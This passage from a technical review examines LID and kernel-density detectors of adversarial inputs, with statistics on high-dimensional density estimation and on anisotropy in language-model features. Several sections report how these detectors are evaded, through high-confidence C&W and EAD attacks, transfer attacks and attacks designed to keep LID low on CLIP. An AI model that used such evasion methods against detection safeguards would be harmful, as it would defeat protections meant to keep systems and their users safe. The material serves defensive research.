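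The advantage over density also doesn't extend to all models. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scores on vision-language models, which relate images to captions. LID used several layers and a trained logistic regression, while density used one layer and a simple threshold. On attacked ImageNet photographs, LID and density were almost equal for a version of CLIP, at 0.99 each. For ALBEF, density did better, at 0.97 against 0.92. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean after scaling each direction by how much normal data vary along it, reached more than 0.99. LID beat density, by 0.79 to 0.67, when the attack targeted the features in which ALBEF combines image and text.

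### How local are 20 neighbours out of 100?

The estimator's derivation assumes a very small neighbourhood, but 20 neighbours out of 100 are a fifth of the sample. If data filled a 10-dimensional ball evenly, the fifth of the points nearest the centre would extend to 85% of the ball's radius. The nearest 20 out of 50,000 points would extend to 46%.

The number of classes creates another problem. All three datasets have ten, so a random batch of 100 contains about ten images of each. The 20 nearest neighbours of a normal image must therefore include about ten from other classes, even if the network separates the classes perfectly.

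Suppose that a normal image has ten neighbours from its own class at a distance of 0.01 and ten from other classes at a distance of 1. Its estimated LID is 0.43. An attacked image that lies between classes might have ten neighbours at 0.7 and ten at 1, which gives an estimate of 5.6, 13 times as high. The score depends on how clearly the image belongs to one class, and neither estimate describes the dimension of a surface.

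This may explain part of what Ma and colleagues observed. In their CIFAR-10 network, single-layer LID scores began to distinguish attacked images only in the fully connected layers near the end, and most clearly in the final layer. That layer outputs ten class probabilities that sum to 1, so its features can vary in at most nine dimensions. If attacks worked by exploiting a very large number of coordinates, there would be no reason to expect the clearest difference there. If class membership drives the score, an attack that ends among examples of the wrong class should be hard to detect. BIM-B could still be easy to detect, because it probably moves past those examples.

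Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used neighbourhoods that were even less local. For CLIP they took 100 neighbours from a batch of 128, and the AUC was still 0.99 or higher in all their classification tests on the version of the model mentioned above. Because those neighbours make up 78% of the batch, the estimate mainly measures how the image relates to the data as a whole.

Ma and colleagues obtained a higher best AUC against the C&W-type attack when they used larger batches of 1,000 images. They varied $k$ from 10% to 90% of the batch, so even the smallest neighbourhood contained 100 images. The improvement may therefore come from a smaller sampling error rather than from more local neighbourhoods.

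Increasing $k$ creates another difficulty. In their work on small neighbourhoods, Amsaleg and colleagues note that estimators generally need more than 100 neighbours, but a neighbourhood of that size often mixes natural groups with different dimensions. They propose an estimator that also uses the distances between the neighbours. With 20 neighbours, its estimates vary less and stay about the same for outlying points. This helps in measuring dimension but may hurt detection, since inflated values at outlying points could be what reveals an attack.

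Another response is to stop averaging. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) describes multiLID, a variant that keeps the value $-\ln(r_i/r_k)$ for each neighbour, because the sum in the LID formula mixes growth close to the image with growth further away. With 10 neighbours and 8 layers, the classifier receives 80 numbers instead of 8. It can then learn any consistent pattern in the distances, even one unrelated to dimension.

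### More confident attacks and attacks made on another model

Ma and colleagues presented their detector as a proof of concept. Their main aim was to describe the regions in which attacked images lie, and they ran the attacks with default settings instead of searching for the strongest versions. They acknowledged that LID estimates are unstable in batches of 100 but thought that training made up for this. They also left open how a detector should handle attacks of varying confidence. An attack designed to keep LID low mostly failed in their tests. A later attack of this kind, by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, lowered the AUC of an LID detector on another version of CLIP from 0.99 to 0.32 on one collection of photographs, but on a second collection the AUC was still 0.84.

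Even attackers who know nothing of the detector can weaken it by changing a setting. The C&W attack has a confidence parameter, which sets how far the score of the wrong class must exceed those of the other classes. At 0, the attack stops just past the decision boundary. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the detector accepted 97% of high-confidence attacked images as normal, almost the same share as for unaltered images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, raised the parameter in steps to 40, using the networks of Ma and colleagues, batches of 100 and 20 neighbours. They trained a new detector for each setting, so every detector had already seen attacks of exactly the kind it had to detect. They also trained one on a mixture of all five settings:

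| Confidence | AUC, MNIST | Detected, MNIST | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Detected, CIFAR-10 | AUC after mixed training, CIFAR-10 | Detected after mixed training, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 59% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.84 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 54% | 0.94 | 65% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 37% | 0.83 | 43% | 0.82 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.78 | 31% | 0.83 | 43% | 0.82 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 49% | 0.83 | 40% | 0.82 | 42% |

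On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of the least confident attacks but only about 40% of the most confident ones. Lu and colleagues don't state the false positive rate behind these percentages, so the AUC is a more reliable measure. It also fell, from 0.99 to 0.83. On MNIST, the AUC was only 0.89 even at confidence 0, compared with the 0.99 that Ma and colleagues had measured.

If the score depends on class membership, we would expect this loss of accuracy at higher confidence, because a more confident attack moves the image further into the wrong class. This might also explain why mixed training worked poorly, which surprised Lu and colleagues. If attacks near the boundary raise the LID and attacks deep inside a class leave it normal or lower it, a logistic regression can't capture both patterns with one set of weights. Lu and colleagues didn't publish the LID values needed to test this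 explanation.

They also tried EAD, a relative of C&W that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes and so tends to concentrate changes in fewer pixels. EAD didn't need high confidence to get past the detector. At confidence 0 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 43% or 65% of EAD images, depending on the rule for choosing the final image, compared with 89% of C&W images.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues made the attacked images on one network and tested them on a second network that had the detector. They had again trained the detector on the same attack at the same confidence, but with images made on its own network. The CIFAR-10 results are hard to interpret because the second network still classified between 69% and 96% of the attacked images correctly, and a low detection rate for harmless images is not a failure of the detector.

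The MNIST results at confidence 40 are more informative. Nearly all the attacks succeeded, and the second network correctly classified 5% of the C&W images and 2% of the EAD images. The detector caught only 36% of the C&W images and 31% of the EAD images. It had caught more of the images made to attack its own network at the same confidence, 49% for C&W and 46% to 49% for EAD.

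## Why density estimation fails in high dimensions, and when low-dimensional structure rescues it

Density estimates become unreliable at dimensions far below 768, the size of a BERT-base feature vector. If features varied in 768 independent directions, no reference set would be large enough, and the sample assumption would fail for both detectors. The detectors can work only if the features vary in far fewer directions.

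### How many examples an accurate density needs

The error of a kernel density estimate has two parts. One is the bias from blurring, which is proportional to $h^2$ if the density is smooth, with bounded second derivatives, and $h$ is the bandwidth. The other is the variance due to chance. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the number within reach is proportional to $nh^d$, and the variance is proportional to $1/(nh^d)$. The mean squared error is therefore about

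$$C_1 h^4 + \frac{C_2}{n h^d}$$

The error is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, and it then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. No other estimator has a better worst-case rate for densities of this kind, by a theorem in Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation*.

Halving the error takes 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension, 27 times as many in 15 dimensions, and about $10^{58}$ times as many in 768 dimensions.

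*Submanifold Density Estimation* (Ozakin and Gray, 2009) cites a table by the statistician Bernard Silverman that lists the sample sizes density estimation needs in different dimensions. For a standard normal distribution and a Gaussian kernel of the best width, Silverman calculated how many points it takes to bring the relative mean squared error at the centre below 0.1, a modest goal that allows a typical error of about 30%.

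| Dimension | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 4 | 223 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 6 | 2,790 |
| 7 | 10,700 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 9 | 187,000 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

For this case the relative error has an exact formula, which reproduces the table:

$$\left(1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[\big(h^2(2+h^2)\big)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right]$$

The same formula gives about 2.8 billion points for 15 dimensions and more than $10^{1000}$ for 768.

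The convergence rate alone understates the difficulty. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, starts from 100 points in one dimension and ignores the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. On that basis, eight dimensions require just over 600 times as many points as one. Silverman's sample sizes grow by a factor of about 11,000 over the same range, because the constants get worse too.

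### Why distances become alike

Both detectors work with distances, which lose much of their contrast in high dimensions. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved this under a general condition. Let $D$ be the distance from a query point to a random data point, and suppose that for some $p > 0$

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{D^p}{E[D^p]}\right) \to 0$$

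as the dimension grows. Then, for a fixed number of data points and any $\epsilon > 0$, the probability that the farthest point is at most $1+\epsilon$ times as far away as the nearest approaches 1.

Independent coordinates with the same distribution satisfy the condition. The squared distance is then a sum of $d$ independent terms, so its mean grows like $d$ but its standard deviation only like $\sqrt d$. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points and 1,000 queries. With independent uniform coordinates, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Independence isn't necessary, however. The results were almost the same when every coordinate was correlated with all the others.

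The effect can also appear in real data. Beyer and colleagues ran queries on a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far from the query as the nearest image.

Distances keep their contrast if the data have few degrees of freedom. When Beyer and colleagues placed points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast stayed about as large as in two dimensions. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse of Beyer and colleagues' theorem, which means that distances lose their contrast only if their spread relative to their average vanishes. One can therefore test for the problem by measuring this relative spread in a set of features.

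Tight clusters also help, which matters for fine-tuned features because training groups them by class. A query inside a cluster is much closer to that cluster than to the others, but the distances within the cluster can still be almost equal. A query outside all the clusters, such as an attacked input that has left its own class without reaching another, may have no clearly nearest cluster. KDE can still flag such an input if it is far from all the data, but the identity of its neighbours then means little.

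### An example with 768 independent coordinates

Suppose that each of 768 coordinates is an independent standard normal variable. The difference between two points in one coordinate has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance is the sum of these squares, so it has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{768 \times 8} \approx 78$, which is 5% of the mean. The distance itself is about 39, with a standard deviation of 1.

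Among 10,000 reference points, the nearest to a typical new point is at a distance of about 36 and the farthest at about 43 (squared distances of about 1,290 and 1,810). Even the nearest neighbour is therefore almost as far away as an average point.

With a wide kernel, nearly all points get the same score. If the bandwidth $\sigma$ is 392, ten times the typical distance between points, a typical point scores $e^{-0.01} \approx 0.990$. The score is 0.9895 for points whose squared length is two standard deviations above average and 0.9906 for points two standard deviations below. These small differences reflect only each point's distance from the mean.

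A narrow kernel has the opposite problem. The squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest reference points differ by about 15 on average. With $\sigma = 1$ and a gap of that size, the second-nearest point adds only $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003, times as much to the sum as the nearest. If $r$ is the distance to the nearest of $n$ reference points, the logarithm of the score is then almost exactly

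$$-\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2} - \ln n$$

The detector therefore ranks inputs by the distance to their nearest neighbour, and the other 9,999 reference points have no influence.

Choosing the $\sigma$ that makes left-out points most probable doesn't avoid this. If only the nearest neighbour, at distance $r$, counts, the log-density is $-\frac{d}{2}\ln(\pi\sigma^2) - r^2/\sigma^2 - \ln n$, which is largest at $\sigma^2 = 2r^2/d$. Here $\sigma^2 = 2 \times 1{,}290/768 \approx 3.4$, so $\sigma \approx 1.8$. At this bandwidth, a neighbour whose squared distance is larger by 15 has only about a hundredth of the nearest neighbour's weight.

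Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, analysed kernel density estimates as the number of points $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together, with $\alpha = (\ln n)/d$ fixed. They found three regimes, depending on the kernel's bandwidth. With a wide kernel, many points contribute and the estimate has the usual bell-shaped error. With a somewhat narrower kernel, the estimate still settles near its average, but occasional large errors become much more common. Below a further threshold, a few nearest points supply almost the whole sum. In the cases they analysed, the bandwidth that gives the best fit lies in this last regime. For 10,000 normally distributed points in 768 dimensions, their theory gives a threshold of $\sigma \approx 3.7$, about twice the best bandwidth of 1.8.

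Biroli and Mézard also simulated 100,000 data sets of 164 points in 51 dimensions. With a narrow kernel, the average density estimate at a point was much higher than the typical estimate, because in a few data sets a reference point fell unusually close. A new reference set of the same size can therefore greatly change the score of the same input.

A nearest-neighbour distance can still be a useful anomaly score, but it doesn't estimate how common an input is. A single mislabelled or unusual reference example can also make an attack look normal.

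### When the density itself misleads

A larger sample would not remove every difficulty, because even the true density can be a poor guide to what is normal.

If the data lie exactly on a thin surface, they have no density in the full space. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane. A small disc of radius $\epsilon$ centred on a point of the circle contains a fraction of about $\epsilon/\pi$ of the points and has an area of $\pi\epsilon^2$. The density inside it is therefore about $1/(\pi^2\epsilon)$, which is 1 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 10 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. As its bandwidth shrinks, a KDE diverges on the circle and goes to zero everywhere else. The usual ways of choosing a bandwidth then fail. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, cross-validation on such data favours a bandwidth of zero. Exact duplicates, which text collections often contain, have the same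 effect.

Density also depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function $f$ transforms the data, the density at $x$ changes to

$$p_{new}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}$$

where the determinant of $J_f$, the matrix of derivatives, measures how much $f$ stretches the space near $x$. Suppose that $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The point 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and the point 0.1 a density of 0.2, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we record $x^3$ instead of $x$, the density becomes $2x/(3x^2) = 2/(3x)$. The first point now has a density of 0.74 and the second 6.7, so the order has reversed although the data contain exactly the same information.

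Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that an invertible change of coordinates can give points almost any ranking by density, or make the density the same everywhere. They argue that with unlimited data, a sound anomaly detector should give the same answer in any coordinates, which density-based detectors don't. A density detector therefore implicitly assumes that its coordinates are the right ones. Each layer of a neural network is one possible choice of coordinates, and density may rank the same texts differently in two layers even if neither loses information.

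Stretching an axis by a constant factor is less harmful in theory, because it changes every density by the same factor and so preserves the ranking. KDE with round bumps of fixed width does not guarantee this, so rescaling a unit changes the scores, as Armenta pointed out. LID is more robust in principle, because a smooth invertible transformation does not change the dimension of the data around a point, and therefore does not change the theoretical LID. But it does change the distances to 20 real neighbours, which changes the estimate.

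The densest point may also be nothing like the data. In the example with 768 normal coordinates, the density peaks at the origin, where it is about $10^{167}$ times as high as at a typical point. Yet almost all points lie about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ from the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in that distance. The region near the origin has so little volume that no sample would ever land there. A detector with a density threshold would therefore accept the origin as the most normal input.

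KDE has the same blind spot. The mean, which is at the origin, is about 28 from a typical reference point, while two reference points are about 39 apart. A feature vector near the mean is therefore closer to the reference points than they are to one another, and it is also likely to be a hub. KDE would score an attack as extremely normal if it produced features unusually close to the mean.

One remedy Le Lan and Dinh discuss is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-density is far from the average in either direction and would catch the origin. But typicality also depends on the coordinates. If a transformation makes the density uniform, every input passes the test.

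### Why LID estimates fall short of high dimensions

The LID estimator needs close neighbours, even though it does not need a density. In $m$ dimensions, halving the radius that contains 20 neighbours takes $2^m$ times as many points, or about a million times as many when $m = 20$. With any realistic sample, the neighbourhood therefore extends into regions where the data thin out. The number of neighbours within radius $r$ then grows more slowly than $r^m$, and the estimate is too low. This explains why Amsaleg and colleagues obtained an estimate of only 14.5 from 10,000 points in 20 dimensions.

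The shortfall is much larger in the 768-dimensional example. Calculated from the distribution of distances, the estimated LID of a typical point is roughly 160 when the neighbours are the 20 nearest of 10,000 points, and roughly 90 when they are the 20 nearest of 100. Ma and colleagues used the second setting for two of their data sets.

Other estimators of dimension share this weakness. Beyer and colleagues used a method that divides the space into cells and measures how the data fill them. On artificial data with a true dimension of 2 inside a 100-dimensional space, it estimated 1.6. On two real data sets it produced no estimate, because splitting each coordinate once already put most points into different cells.

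The bias shrinks the differences between points' LID estimates but doesn't necessarily reverse their order, since a higher true dimension still tends to give a higher estimate. An attack that moved a text from a region of dimension 15 to one of dimension 768 would raise the estimate far less than fiftyfold, but the detector can still work with the smaller increase. Detection would be harder if normal texts had dimensions of 50 or 100, where the estimates are both too low and close together.

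### How a low-dimensional surface helps

If the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the difficulty of density estimation depends on the dimension of that surface. *Kernel Density Estimation on Riemannian Manifolds* (Pelletier, 2005) adapts KDE to data on a known curved surface by measuring distances along it. Its error depends on the surface's dimension in the same way that the error of ordinary KDE depends on the dimension of the space. But nobody knows what surface a language model's features lie on, so a detector can't use this method directly.

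Ozakin and Gray removed that obstacle. They kept ordinary straight-line distances and changed only the constant in front of the sum, from $1/h^N$ to $1/h^m$, where $N$ is the ambient dimension and $m$ the dimension of the surface. Seen from close up, a smooth surface looks flat, and the straight line between two nearby points is almost as long as the path along the surface. With a narrow kernel, only nearby points count. The mean squared error is then at most

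$$C_b h^4 + \frac{C_V}{n h^m}$$

for large samples. With the best bandwidth it shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-4/(4+m)}$, whatever the value of $N$.

They tested this on up to about 200,000 points. For a spiral in the plane (dimension 1), the error fell as $n^{-0.80}$, exactly as the theory predicts. For a hemisphere (dimension 2), they measured an exponent of −0.69, against a prediction of −0.67. Both examples are far simpler than language-model features, and the method requires a smooth surface whose dimension is known in advance.

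The density detector benefits from this without any change. Feinman and colleagues' formula has no constant in front of the average, and a constant would not affect the ranking anyway. Ordinary KDE scores are therefore already proportional to the estimate that Ozakin and Gray recommend.

Density estimation is much easier if features with 768 coordinates lie near a 15-dimensional surface. With 50,000 reference examples, the factor $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ is 0.95 for $d = 768$, so the error is barely lower than with one example. For $d = 15$ the factor is 0.10. Neighbours are also clearly closer than other points again. In normally distributed data with 15 coordinates, the nearest of 10,000 reference points is about 2.5 away from a typical point, less than half the average distance of 5.4. But 15 dimensions are still too many for an accurate density estimate, which would need 2.8 billion points.

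Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension*, proved a more general result, which doesn't require a smooth surface. They define the volume dimension $d_{vol}$ by how quickly the probability inside a small ball shrinks with its radius, at the point where it shrinks most slowly. For the detector's score, their bound implies a sampling error of at most about

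$$C\sqrt{\frac{h^{d_{vol}} \ln(1/h)}{n}}$$

at all points simultaneously, under weak conditions on the data. The bound concerns only the error due to chance and not the blurring from the kernel. More recently, Kendrick (2025) proved that a modified estimator converges to the true density on a wider class of sets, including the solution sets of polynomial equations.

The theorem of Kim and colleagues also covers data that lie on several surfaces of different dimensions, but more data can't make a detector's scores comparable across those surfaces, because the score on a surface of dimension $m$ is proportional to $h^m$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. Suppose that some normal texts lie on a 5-dimensional surface and others on a 15-dimensional one, both of about unit size. With $h = 0.1$, the second group scores about $10^{10}$ times lower than the first. A single threshold would flag the second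 group long before it caught an attack on the first. KDE, like LID, therefore has to assume that the manifold's dimension is fairly stable. Separate thresholds for each class would help only if the dimension is stable within a class.

### Attacks that leave the surface

These theorems concern points on the surface, whereas the departure assumption places attacked inputs off it. For a flat surface, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let $x$ lie at a distance $\delta$ from the surface and let $x_0$ be the closest point on it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from $x$ to every reference point $x_i$ on the surface is $\delta^2 + \|x_0 - x_i\|^2$. The first term is the same for all of them, so

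$$\hat K(x) = e^{-\delta^2/\sigma^2}\,\hat K(x_0)$$

An attack that moves the features two bandwidths off the surface lowers the score to 2% of its original value, and one that moves them three bandwidths lowers it to 0.01%. A narrower kernel makes the detector more sensitive to such movements but also makes the scores of normal points more erratic.

Real features also scatter around the surface, and even slight scatter adds up over hundreds of extra dimensions. Suppose 15 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 753 have a standard deviation of 0.1. The 753 small coordinates then add about 15 to the squared distance between any two points, which is more than the squared distance of about 6 between a point and its nearest neighbour in the 15 main directions.

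The added amount varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so it lowers all KDE scores by a similar factor and mostly preserves their order. LID, however, depends on the ratios of distances, which the added amount pushes towards 1. With 20 neighbours out of 10,000, this more than doubles the LID estimate of an ordinary point, so the estimate would match neither the dimension of the surface nor that of the full space.

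### Ranking without an accurate density

Detection is easier than density estimation because only the order of the scores matters. If every estimate is ten times too high, the AUC doesn't change. Errors that vary from point to point also do little harm if attacks lower the score by much more, such as when estimates are randomly off by a factor of two but attacks reduce the score to 2% of its original value.

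The Carnegie Mellon notes similarly recommend a less ambitious goal, suggesting that in high dimensions it is enough to find the regions that contain most of the data. One option is to fix the bandwidth and estimate the blurred density instead of the true one. The error then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. This helps less than the rate implies, because in the 768-dimensional example with the best bandwidth, the score of a typical point is smaller than $10^{-150}$, and an absolute error of 0.01 would be far larger than the score itself. With a bandwidth wide enough to avoid this, all points have almost the same score.

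A detector can control its false positive rate without an accurate density estimate if it ranks a new text's estimated density against those of normal texts. In a simple version, the detector scores 999 normal texts that were not used to build the estimate, and flags a new text if its score is among the lowest 100 of the 1,000. If the new text comes from the same source as the others, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, so the detector flags 10% of normal texts however bad the estimate is. This guarantee depends on the reference assumption, and it does not cover how many attacks the detector will catch.

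The best possible ranking depends on where the attacks land, because by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the optimal score is the ratio of the density of anomalies to the density of normal inputs. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that if anomalies are spread evenly over the feature space, the numerator is constant, so ranking inputs by low normal density is optimal. Attacks are unlikely to be spread evenly, since each starts from a normal input and stops near a decision boundary or beyond it. Whether anomalies are spread evenly also depends on the choice of coordinates, so the objection of Le Lan and Dinh still applies.

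Järve and colleagues tested density in a learned feature space. They took 512-dimensional features from ResNet-18 image classifiers and tried to detect images from other data sets. This task is related to attack detection but differs from it, because nobody had designed the images to deceive the classifier. The unfamiliar images were either similar to the training data ("near") or very different from it ("far"). The AUCs of four detectors were:

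| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Single bell-shaped distribution | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Density from a diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

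KDE performed close to chance on ImageNet-200 and did worst in every column. Even fitting one bell-shaped distribution to each coordinate separately did better. A diffusion model, which learns the density using a neural network trained to remove noise from the features, came close to the nearest-neighbour method on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small for that dataset's 200 classes.

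The gap between KDE and nearest neighbours is surprising, because a narrow kernel should produce nearly the same ranking as the distance to the nearest neighbour. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The two methods may have differed in how they scaled the features, how many neighbours they used or how large their reference sets were. If any of these explains the gap, details that look minor in the formula can decide whether a distance-based detector works.

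## Whether distance between language-model features measures similarity

Both detectors treat closeness in feature space as a sign that two inputs are similar. But in many language models, a few coordinates determine most of the distance between two texts, and these coordinates often reflect punctuation or position in the text more than meaning. How much this harms a detector depends on the model, the layer and the distance measure.

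### Anisotropy

Much of the evidence concerns cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the anisotropy of a layer by the expected cosine of two random tokens $x$ and $y$, where $f(x)$ is the layer's vector for $x$:

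$$A = E\big[\cos(f(x), f(y))\big]$$

If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, $A$ would be 0. Ethayarajh estimated it from 1,000 random words and found it above zero in almost every layer of three models. In GPT-2, $A$ was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where two random words look nearly identical by this measure.

KDE and LID use Euclidean distance, so a high average cosine between features is not in itself a problem for them. Adding the same large vector to every feature vector pushes all cosines towards 1 but leaves the distances unchanged, because the added vector cancels when we subtract one feature vector from another. Distance becomes a worse measure of similarity only if a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) accordingly uses a stricter definition of isotropy, which requires features to have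 equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

The two definitions can rank models differently. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.70 for E5-large, a model trained to place similar sentences close together, but its most variable coordinate accounted for only 0.2% of the total variance. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had a lower average cosine of 0.57, but a single coordinate accounted for 15% of the variance.

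### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, defined the contribution of coordinate $i$ as

$$CC_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They averaged this over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia and divided by the average cosine. With 768 coordinates, an even split would give each one 0.13%. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of four transformers, with two older methods that assign each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers:

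| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.13 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | – | 0.10 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

One to three dominant dimensions produce nearly all of the anisotropy in the transformers. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five dimensions from each layer, the average cosine similarity never exceeded 0.25.

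They also tested which coordinates determine whether one pair looks more similar than another. In BERT's last layer, cosines computed without one coordinate explained only 21% of the variance in the original cosines, but Euclidean distances computed without the most variable coordinate still explained 99% of the variance in the original distances. In the layer below, the figure for Euclidean distance was only 43%. In GPT-2, the coordinates left after removing three explained at most 26% of the variance in layers 3 to 10 and 33% in layer 12.

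These results are for single tokens in models without fine-tuning. They suggest that a detector using Euclidean distance in BERT's last layer may avoid a problem that would ruin the same detector in most layers of GPT-2.

### When one coordinate swamps the distance

Suppose that feature vectors have five coordinates. The first has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other four have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new text $x$ and two reference texts $a$ and $b$ have the vectors

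$$x=(100,1,1,1,1),\quad a=(101,-1,-1,-1,-1),\quad b=(110,1,1,1,1)$$

We standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives $x=(0,1,1,1,1)$, $a=(0.1,-1,-1,-1,-1)$ and $b=(1,1,1,1,1)$. Text $a$ differs from $x$ by two standard deviations in each of the last four coordinates. Text $b$ differs from $x$ only in the first coordinate, by one standard deviation, which is an ordinary amount.

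| Pair | Squared distance, raw | Squared distance, standardised | Cosine, raw | Cosine, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $a$ | 17 | 16.01 | 0.999 | −0.999 |
| $x$ and $b$ | 100 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.894 |

In the raw features, $a$ is the nearest neighbour of $x$, and standardising reverses the order. With thousands of reference texts, the raw neighbour list would fill up with texts whose first coordinate happens to be very close to that of $x$, and LID would estimate a dimension from the distances to them.

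One bandwidth can't suit both kinds of coordinate. With $\sigma = 10$, which suits the first coordinate, an attack that moved all four small coordinates by two standard deviations would lower a bump's height only from 1 to 0.85. With $\sigma = 2$, which suits the small coordinates, $b$ contributes $e^{-25}$, or about $10^{-11}$, so ordinary variation in the first coordinate makes a normal text look isolated. After standardising, $\sigma = 2$ works for all five coordinates, and $b$ contributes 0.78 while $a$ contributes 0.02.

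A coordinate's share of the total variance is also its share of the average squared distance between random texts, but it can have a much larger influence on which pairs of texts are closer than others. Parupudi found that the top coordinate held 8.4% of the variance in RoBERTa-base and 1.5% in BERT-base. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, and the other 767 shared the remaining variance equally, the top one would account for 87% of the variation in squared distances for RoBERTa but only 15% for BERT.

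### Punctuation, position and text length

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, rather than encoding what a text means. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds extreme values at start tokens and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. If a detector uses the last token's vector, two unrelated reviews that both end in a full stop could therefore look close, and removing the full stop from a review could make it look far from the original.

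Averaging over tokens creates a different problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in two decoder-only models, Qwen2 and Phi-3, averages over all tokens had a cosine of about 1 for essentially any pair of words, even a random one, until the first token was excluded. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) explains that a few very large coordinates force the first token's vector into a fixed direction.

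Averaging token vectors can turn distance into a measure of text length. If every text starts with the same marker, the first token of a decoder-only model always has the same vector $v$. This token contributes $v/n$ to an average over $n$ tokens, so it adds $v(1/n - 1/m)$ to the difference between texts of $n$ and $m$ tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the first token had such a value in one coordinate, texts of 20 and 25 tokens would differ there by 80, which adds 6,400 to their squared distance. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

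Another option is to use the last layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks add the huge values and late blocks cancel them, so only the layers in between contain them. But the last layer has its own dominant dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* between 4 and 38 of them in each of eight models with 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. These dimensions take extreme values for most inputs, whereas the huge values in the middle layers occur at only a few tokens.

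### The dispute over the cause

Researchers have attributed anisotropy to token frequency, to attention and to the way a model encodes position.

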